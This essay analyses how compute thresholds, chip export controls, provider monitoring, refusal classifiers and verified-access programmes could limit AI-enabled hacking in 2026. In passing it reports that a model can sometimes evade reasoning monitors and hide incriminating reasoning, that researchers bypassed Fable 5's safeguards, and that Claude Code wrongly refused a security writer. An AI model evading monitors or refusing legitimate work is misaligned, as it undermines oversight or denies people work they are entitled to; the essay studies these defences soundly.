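A training compute threshold is useful only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Ord argues that inference scaling makes it a worse guide. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so the model falls below it despite matching one that is a hundred times above it. Few people could afford that much inference on every task, but Ord expects them to use it first on a few important ones. These could well include an attack on a valuable target.

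Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument against published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, regardless of when the models were released. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given level of inference compute. Reaching the same performance with 10 times less training compute took about 25 times more inference compute.

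Ord and Ruiloba Portilla roughly agree on how much more inference it would take to replace a thousandfold increase in training. If each factor of 10 in training takes a factor of 25 in inference, the total is about 16,000 times more inference, and Ord's example has 10,000. They disagree about whether inference can replace that much training. Ruiloba Portilla doubts it, because scores level off first. Ord agrees that current methods plateau and that getting past the plateaus takes a lot of research, but he points out that AI companies are doing this research. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

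The factor of 25 is a rough estimate from one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, not 25, though both fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and does less work per token. The real difference in inference compute is therefore probably smaller than the difference in tokens.

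One possible repair is to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it calls imperfect. With Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, the sum would be roughly:

score = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(inference compute)

Users choose the inference budget after a model is released, and they choose a different one for each task. A regulator would therefore have to assume a budget, and the model's score would depend on that assumption.

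Ord also suggests setting a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models refined to use a lot of inference, or classifying models by how well they do in tests with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Office already has the power to classify models by their abilities, but California's SB 53 doesn't allow this. Testing seems the better option for hacking, because AISI found large differences between results at 2 million and 50 million tokens that training compute alone would not have predicted.

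Developers can also use inference to train stronger models, by having a model work on problems for a long time, training a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. This inference counts as training compute under the EU's Act, so the threshold still applies. But Ord points out that oversight starts only when the developer puts the model on the EU market, so a much stronger model could exist inside a company before then. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies run such a loop with language models. He did find that running one is getting cheaper, since the cost of one standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year, though other ways of calculating the average gave factors from 27 to 32,000.

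### Why exam scores level off and hacking scores keep rising

Ruiloba Portilla and AISI tested different tasks at very different budgets, which may explain why he found plateaus while AISI found success on security tasks still rising at 50 million tokens. His main analysis uses science questions, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. His token counts are for a whole benchmark, so 1.6 million tokens on GPQA-Diamond is only about 8,000 per question if the model answered each one once. AISI allowed about 6,000 times as many per task. AISI's count includes text that the agent rereads, so the difference in newly written text is smaller, though still very large.

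The tasks probably matter as much as the budgets, because an agent attacking a test system can check its ideas as it goes, while a model answering exam questions without tools mostly can't.

Each point on Ruiloba Portilla's curves is the average of the ten best scores among all models that used a similar number of tokens, so the curves also don't follow a single model as its budget grows. A curve can flatten because the models that use the most tokens aren't the best ones, even if each model would still gain from using more. He left out repeated attempts too, and says they need more study.

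The plateaus Ruiloba Portilla found are therefore weak evidence about hacking, but his finding that heavily trained models stay ahead is more likely to apply to it. He compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla thinks larger models benefit more on harder and longer tasks, which would include most serious attacks.

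AISI found that newer models gain more from large inference budgets. This fits the view that models trained with more compute make better use of inference compute, although newer models aren't always trained with more compute. If that view is right, someone with a weak model can't simply buy enough tokens to match a strong one, so a rule that affects who can train strong models still affects who can attack well.

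### How little computation one attack needs

A common rule of thumb gives the computation in a run:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and a run of 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed on The Last Ones:

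2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 10^19 operations

The table compares this with the training thresholds.

| Threshold | Operations | Runs of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI team's proposal, approval needed | 10^22 | 1,000 |
| MIRI team's proposal, post-training ban | 10^23 | 10,000 |
| MIRI team's proposal, training ban | 10^24 | 100,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 1 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 10 million |

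The figure of 10^19 is probably too high. Most of an agent's tokens are text it has already read, and a provider that stores the earlier results can avoid repeating most of the calculation. But the formula omits the work of relating each new token to a long history, which could raise the total by a few times. Neither correction matters much, because the lowest threshold is a thousand times higher. The thresholds also apply only to training, so nobody adds up a user's tokens to compare with them. The table shows only that lowering a training threshold, or applying the same number to inference, would not catch an individual attack.

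A large campaign, however, could exceed the MIRI team's lowest threshold. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, which would buy about 520 billion tokens at $2.30 per million, the price implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. On a model with 50 billion active parameters, processing that many tokens would take about 5 × 10^22 operations, which is above the MIRI team's lowest threshold but only half a percent of the EU's. OpenAI's model may be much larger or smaller, so the estimate could easily be off by several times.

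Limits on compute hinder attacks on many targets more than an attack on one. In AISI's illustration, halving the budget for an attack lowers the chance of success by only about 5 percentage points. But an attacker who spends a fixed number of tokens on each target can attack only half as many targets with half the total compute. The limits would therefore affect a criminal group that tries thousands of companies much more than a spy agency that wants to get into one.

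### Export controls on chips

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security partly loosened those restrictions. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to case-by-case review, with checks on customers who would use the chips remotely.

Companies that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre's owner needs one too if it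 starts serving such companies later. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the US.

This rule comes closer than any training threshold to controlling the use of inference for hacking. It covers computing power for running advanced models as well as training them, and the bureau lists "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among the threats that prompted it.

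But the limit is far too high to stop an attack. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, in one data centre or a linked group. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, so 12 million is about 760 chips. Those chips can do about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second at 8-bit precision.

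Inference rarely uses chips at full speed, but even at an assumed 10% of full speed, 760 chips could handle about 1,300 runs of 100 million tokens every day. The same chips would need more than six months to train a model with 10^25 operations, even at 40% of full speed. The limit would therefore seriously hinder a company that wants to train a leading model, but hardly hinder a group that wants to use a model it already has.

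Sellers and buyers also don't always follow the rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December at which members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

Export controls might still affect hacking indirectly. The open-weight models that AISI compared with closed ones all came from Chinese companies. If a chip shortage slows these companies down, defenders get more time before attackers can download a strong model. But AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones fell between 2025 and 2026, even though the controls had been in place since 2022. The lag might have been even shorter without them, and the November rule is too recent to have had an effect.

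Chip controls also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have added export controls on some model weights, but the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removes the classification for weights along with most of the Diffusion Rule's other provisions.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

Some researchers want cloud companies to know who is renting large amounts of computing power, just as banks have to know who their customers are. Ansari describes a proposal for the US to require this for advanced AI development. Cloud companies could then keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules.

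The November export rule already requires part of this. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether somebody in China or another listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would create a channel for cloud providers to voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

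These checks are designed for training. A large training run has one identifiable customer who commits to a long job on thousands of chips. Ansari points out that inference instead arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of which come from other programs. Providers also can't infer much about what a customer does with a model from where it has its headquarters, so a criminal who rents through an ordinary company in a permitted country would pass.

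Strict checks would also be burdensome because the hardware for an attack is so common. A server with eight high-end chips could handle about 14 runs of 100 million tokens a day if the model fits in its memory, under the same assumption of 10% of full speed. Universities, hospitals and small software firms rent the same kind of server, so a rule that covered every such customer would create a lot of paperwork for each attacker caught. Attackers who use a model through its developer's service don't rent any chips, so only the developer or the host of that service could check them.

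Ord expects customer checks to become less effective as inference grows, because many more companies can provide inference than can host a large training run. Checks could still help investigators find out who rented a machine after an attack. But their value depends on how many providers take part, because attackers who want to stay hidden can use any that don't.

### Reports and caps on inference

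The proposal that deals most directly with inference is a California bill. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Under the bill, large developers would have to publish a report every month, in a form that outsiders can verify, showing how much of their compute goes to customers, how much to R&D and how much to making AI safer. The bill would also limit how much compute developers may spend on increasing their models' abilities.

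The reports could show whether a company is putting more of its compute into new models, but they would not reveal attacks, because an attack can use too little compute to stand out. If a developer served a trillion tokens a day, an attack that used 100 million tokens would be about 1/300,000 of its monthly total.

The most relevant proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow or set bounds "on inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include compute. Like California's cap, these limits would apply to developing models, not to what customers do with them. The two competing bills focus on evaluating models and controlling their release.

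Much of the technology for inference rules already exists. Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor inference, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it, and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. He judges these fifteen ready as safeguards only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five.

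Chips could do some of the monitoring themselves. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), explains that training and inference currently produce different patterns of activity, so a monitor can distinguish them. This method may stop working as the two become more alike. Another design, still at an early stage, would let a data centre prove that it had not performed certain operations. Neither method could show whether an agent was attacking a network or testing it with the owner's permission.

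The case for inference rules is strongest for open-weight models on rented hardware, where the hosting company can monitor users even though the developer can't. Ansari notes that retraining removes only the controls inside a model, while those on the platform around it can remain. A law could require every company that hosts large models to verify heavy users, record their usage, and act on reports of abuse. Hosts that charge by the token already count tokens. Such a law wouldn't stop a well-funded group with its own servers, but it would make it harder to run thousands of attacks cheaply and anonymously.

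A cap on each user's tokens is harder to justify. Halving the budget lowers the success rate only slightly, so the cap would have to be very low. On AISI's illustrative curve, cutting the success rate from 30% to 5% takes a cap of 2 million tokens, which would also interrupt a lot of ordinary programming work. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, because newer models tend to need fewer tokens for the same security task. They would also need a way to identify accounts that belong to the same person.

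Rules on inference compute also raise privacy concerns. A regulator can oversee training with a few records about each large run, but overseeing inference could mean keeping records of what millions of people ask a model. Ansari warns that the law on this is much less developed than the technology. Counting tokens without reading them is less intrusive, but an attack and a long coding project can use the same number.

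Caps could hurt defenders more than attackers. The largest published searches for vulnerabilities were defensive, so a limit based on volume would catch them first. By the estimate above, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel used about 5,000 times as much computation as one attack of 100 million tokens. Regulators would almost certainly have to exempt approved defenders. But a company like OpenAI would get approval much more easily than the volunteers who maintain a small open-source library, and attackers can search that library's code too.

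## Can AI companies limit offensive use by watching and restricting access?

AI companies can stop some attacks and slow others if the attackers use models the companies host. The companies see far more than a regulator who counts chips, because every request to a hosted model and every command the model writes passes through their computers. But much legitimate security work looks the same as an attack.

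### What a provider can see

A provider can know who its customers say they are, how they pay, how much they use and what they ask for, but it knows little about the identity of most ordinary users. Security professionals who want fewer restrictions have to provide more identifying information. For Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

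Account behaviour mostly helps reveal stolen accounts. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists logins from unexpected places, sudden spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions. These signs suggest that somebody else is using an account, but do not show what for.

The content of a request is the best evidence of a user's intent, but it can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a product or from somebody planning to break into it. The provider can read the code and the agent's commands, but it can't see whether the owner agreed to the test. A user's assurance that the owner agreed is weak evidence because anybody can give one.

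Providers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. This system looks for misbehaviour by the model, not by its users. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers push it to. A monitor should therefore also check the agent's commands.

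### Refusals and automatic filters

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company tuned the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. These classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to search for vulnerabilities. They also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and it means that someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually get help only with harmless work.

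Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 refused every offensive challenge in the study by Kassianik and colleagues, so the larger margin also seriously hinders legitimate testers.

Refusals have become harder to get past. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

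These percentages don't show how many attacks the refusals would stop. A long attack takes many requests, so a few refusals may be enough to end it. A user may try again, but each refusal gives the provider another reason to look at the account. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. Attackers can also spread misuse across requests, accounts or providers, so each observer sees only part of the evidence.

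### Why spending doesn't identify an attack

Providers may struggle to find attacks by looking at customers' bills, because an attack can cost less than ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, cost $168 with safeguards disabled. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough for 14 of those runs.

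OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users. Spending $168 in one day would stand out on many personal accounts, but not at a company whose programmers run agents all day.

Normal use is also growing too fast for a fixed threshold to work for long. The investor Tunguz reports that OpenAI's median researcher spent $14 a day on AI in late March 2026 and more than $600 by mid-August, when the heaviest tenth were spending over $7,000. An alarm set in March at ten times the median, or $140 a day, would have flagged more than half of OpenAI's researchers by August.

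Token volume is more useful when a provider compares it with the account's own history. If a small business uses fifty times as many tokens overnight, it may have lost control of its account or started using agents, and the provider can ask the business what changed.

Usage volume is also more useful for detecting attacks on many targets. Attacking 1,000 networks at $168 each would cost $168,000, and a new customer who spends that much will probably attract attention. But an OpenAI researcher with median usage would reach the same total in 70 days, so the provider would still have to look at what the customer was doing.

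### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the others. It flags 99 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about one flagged account in 100 is malicious.

More evidence can improve this a lot. The table gives an example with invented numbers. A second automatic check confirms 90% of the malicious accounts that reach it and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent ones. Human reviewers then confirm 95% of the remaining malicious accounts and wrongly confirm 5% of the remaining innocent ones.

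| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 89 | 200 | 31% |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 85 | 10 | 89% |

The second check also makes human review practical. At half an hour per account, reviewing every account the first detector flagged would take about 5,000 hours, while reviewing only those still flagged after the second check takes about 145. The tradeoff is that 15 of the 100 attackers get through.

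A second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A professional penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, will look suspicious to any check that reads commands. If the second check also flagged half of the innocent accounts that the first had flagged, 5,000 would remain, and fewer than 2% of the accounts sent to human reviewers would be malicious. Evidence from another source would be better, such as proof of who employs the tester or a report from a victim.

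The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the provider counts requests or accounts. If a filter wrongly flags one request in 100,000 and each innocent account makes 1,000 requests, it will flag about 1% of those accounts at least once, or roughly 100,000 out of 10 million. Agents increase this share because they send so many requests.

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If one flagged account in 100 is malicious, acting against all of them is worthwhile only if stopping one attacker outweighs the harm to 99 innocent users. Blocking a request does little harm to an innocent user, and with Fable 5, Anthropic sends the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A ban can make someone lose weeks of work, so it makes sense to investigate first if blocking requests can contain the risk in the meantime.

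### What monitoring has caught

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) dates the campaign to mid-September and lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

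Monitoring didn't prevent the attack, since some of the break-ins succeeded, but it let Anthropic end the attackers' access and warn the victims. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company also shared its findings with governments and other firms and built new classifiers.

Finding such cases takes investigators as well as filters. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) credits the discovery to a team that investigates misuse full-time. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how users organise the AI's work now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than their technical skill does. A monitor that judges each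 request separately would miss much of that organisation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, involving suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic says the approach it saw in the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

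Several of these attackers did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. In one case, they went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another, criminals spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. The identity and payment details on such an account belong to an innocent customer, so the provider has to notice a change in behaviour. Monitoring that takes days to identify an attacker can limit a long campaign but will often be too late to protect the first victim.

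Anthropic found malicious hacking only with models weaker than Fable and Mythos, its most capable. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the restrictions work. Fable 5 had been generally available for only about nine weeks by the end of August, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. Attackers may also have avoided detection.

Reports like these can't show what share of attacks a provider catches, because they cover only the attacks it found. Outside investigators could help estimate that share. If they independently traced 20 attacks to a provider's models, and the provider had already caught 15 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 75%. The true rate would probably be lower, because clumsy attacks are easier for both the investigators and the provider to find. No AI company appears to have published such a comparison.

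### Giving professionals more access

Providers can also limit dangerous abilities to users who prove who they are. This helps with the base-rate problem, because many innocent users who look like attackers are security professionals who can prove their occupation.

Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. These were eleven large partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, it released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for trusted partners. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the company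 widened access again in August and added $35 million in credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure.

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three levels of verified access.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
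| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. It forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every level. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' networks needs separate permission.

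Verified accounts are valuable to thieves, so Anthropic also requires strong security. Organisations with Defense access must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have shortened the three-week misuse of the stolen key, unless the thieves could get a new one. Red Team organisations must also run background checks.

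OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was focusing less on what its models could do and more on who could use them, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device.

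OpenAI now has two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Only organisations with Red access get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that solved Zero Energy in every run. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval. When OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra, it gave full access to the model's security abilities to a small group that included the US government and firms protecting critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the firms.

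Google also puts its most capable security configurations behind separate access levels, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. It matters that all three companies restrict access, because if only one did, attackers could switch to another.

### The US government and the withdrawal of two models

In 2026, the US government began to influence who can use the strongest models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to create a secret test of models' hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The framework is voluntary, and the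 order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

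The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the former White House adviser David Sacks, who said the bypass could make "a cyber weapon" work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only a few minor flaws. The company later tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report and said all eight could produce it. If that result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took away little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching it.

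The order took away a tool that defenders were using. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

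Before the restrictions ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale would be based on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A scale like this might have helped settle the June dispute sooner.

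The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. Rozenshtein considers it plausible, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and the Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything by providing those answers to a foreign user. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't clearly cover it.

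The government continued to influence releases after June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. By July, it was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A voluntary framework can work much like a licence if companies expect the government to issue an order when they don't cooperate. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

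In October, the government still hadn't published the framework, and Conner writes that it was unclear which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) also raises concerns about process and transparency. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers. But defenders need to know whether they'll still be able to use a model next month, and publishing the rules for withdrawing a model wouldn't reveal how the test works.

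### Whether the restrictions are worth their cost

The main benefit of restricting a model is delay. Anthropic never offered Mythos 5 to the public without strict safeguards, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that did about as well on AISI's ranges, became available about five months later.

Large organisations could make good use of those months, and some had been using Mythos Preview to search their software for vulnerabilities since April. But a security team that first got a Mythos model through the October programme had only about a month before K3.1 Pro's release. Restricted access therefore helps most if providers admit defenders early. Slow reviews shorten the head start that restriction is meant to give them, and Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

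Monitoring may also deter some attackers, because providers keep records that investigators can use. The June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution is a more serious threat to a criminal in the United States than to a foreign intelligence service, and it does little to deter someone using a stolen account.

One drawback for legitimate users is a loss of privacy. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it keep their data, with some exceptions for organisations that are already exempt. This data can include details of unfixed flaws, so anyone who stole it could learn where to attack. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

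Wrongful refusals are harder to measure because companies don't publish how many there are. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to help a security writer understand malware that targeted Claude Code. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the company's systems may occasionally flag legitimate work, and Anthropic warns that even approved professionals may have some requests blocked.

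Mistakes can also affect people outside security. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says OpenAI closed their account after they used ChatGPT to screen the CVs of penetration testers. The recruiter believes no person reviewed the appeal. Nobody has confirmed these claims, but the base-rate example shows why some cases like this are likely at any provider with millions of customers.

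Verified access seems a better compromise than open access or a general ban, because it puts most of the extra checks on people who want the most dangerous abilities. It is least fair to skilled people who lack formal credentials. Anthropic accepts small testing firms at the Red Team level, but a firm without an established accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A talented newcomer can apply only for Defense access, which doesn't cover exploit development. Criminals can avoid these checks by downloading an open model.
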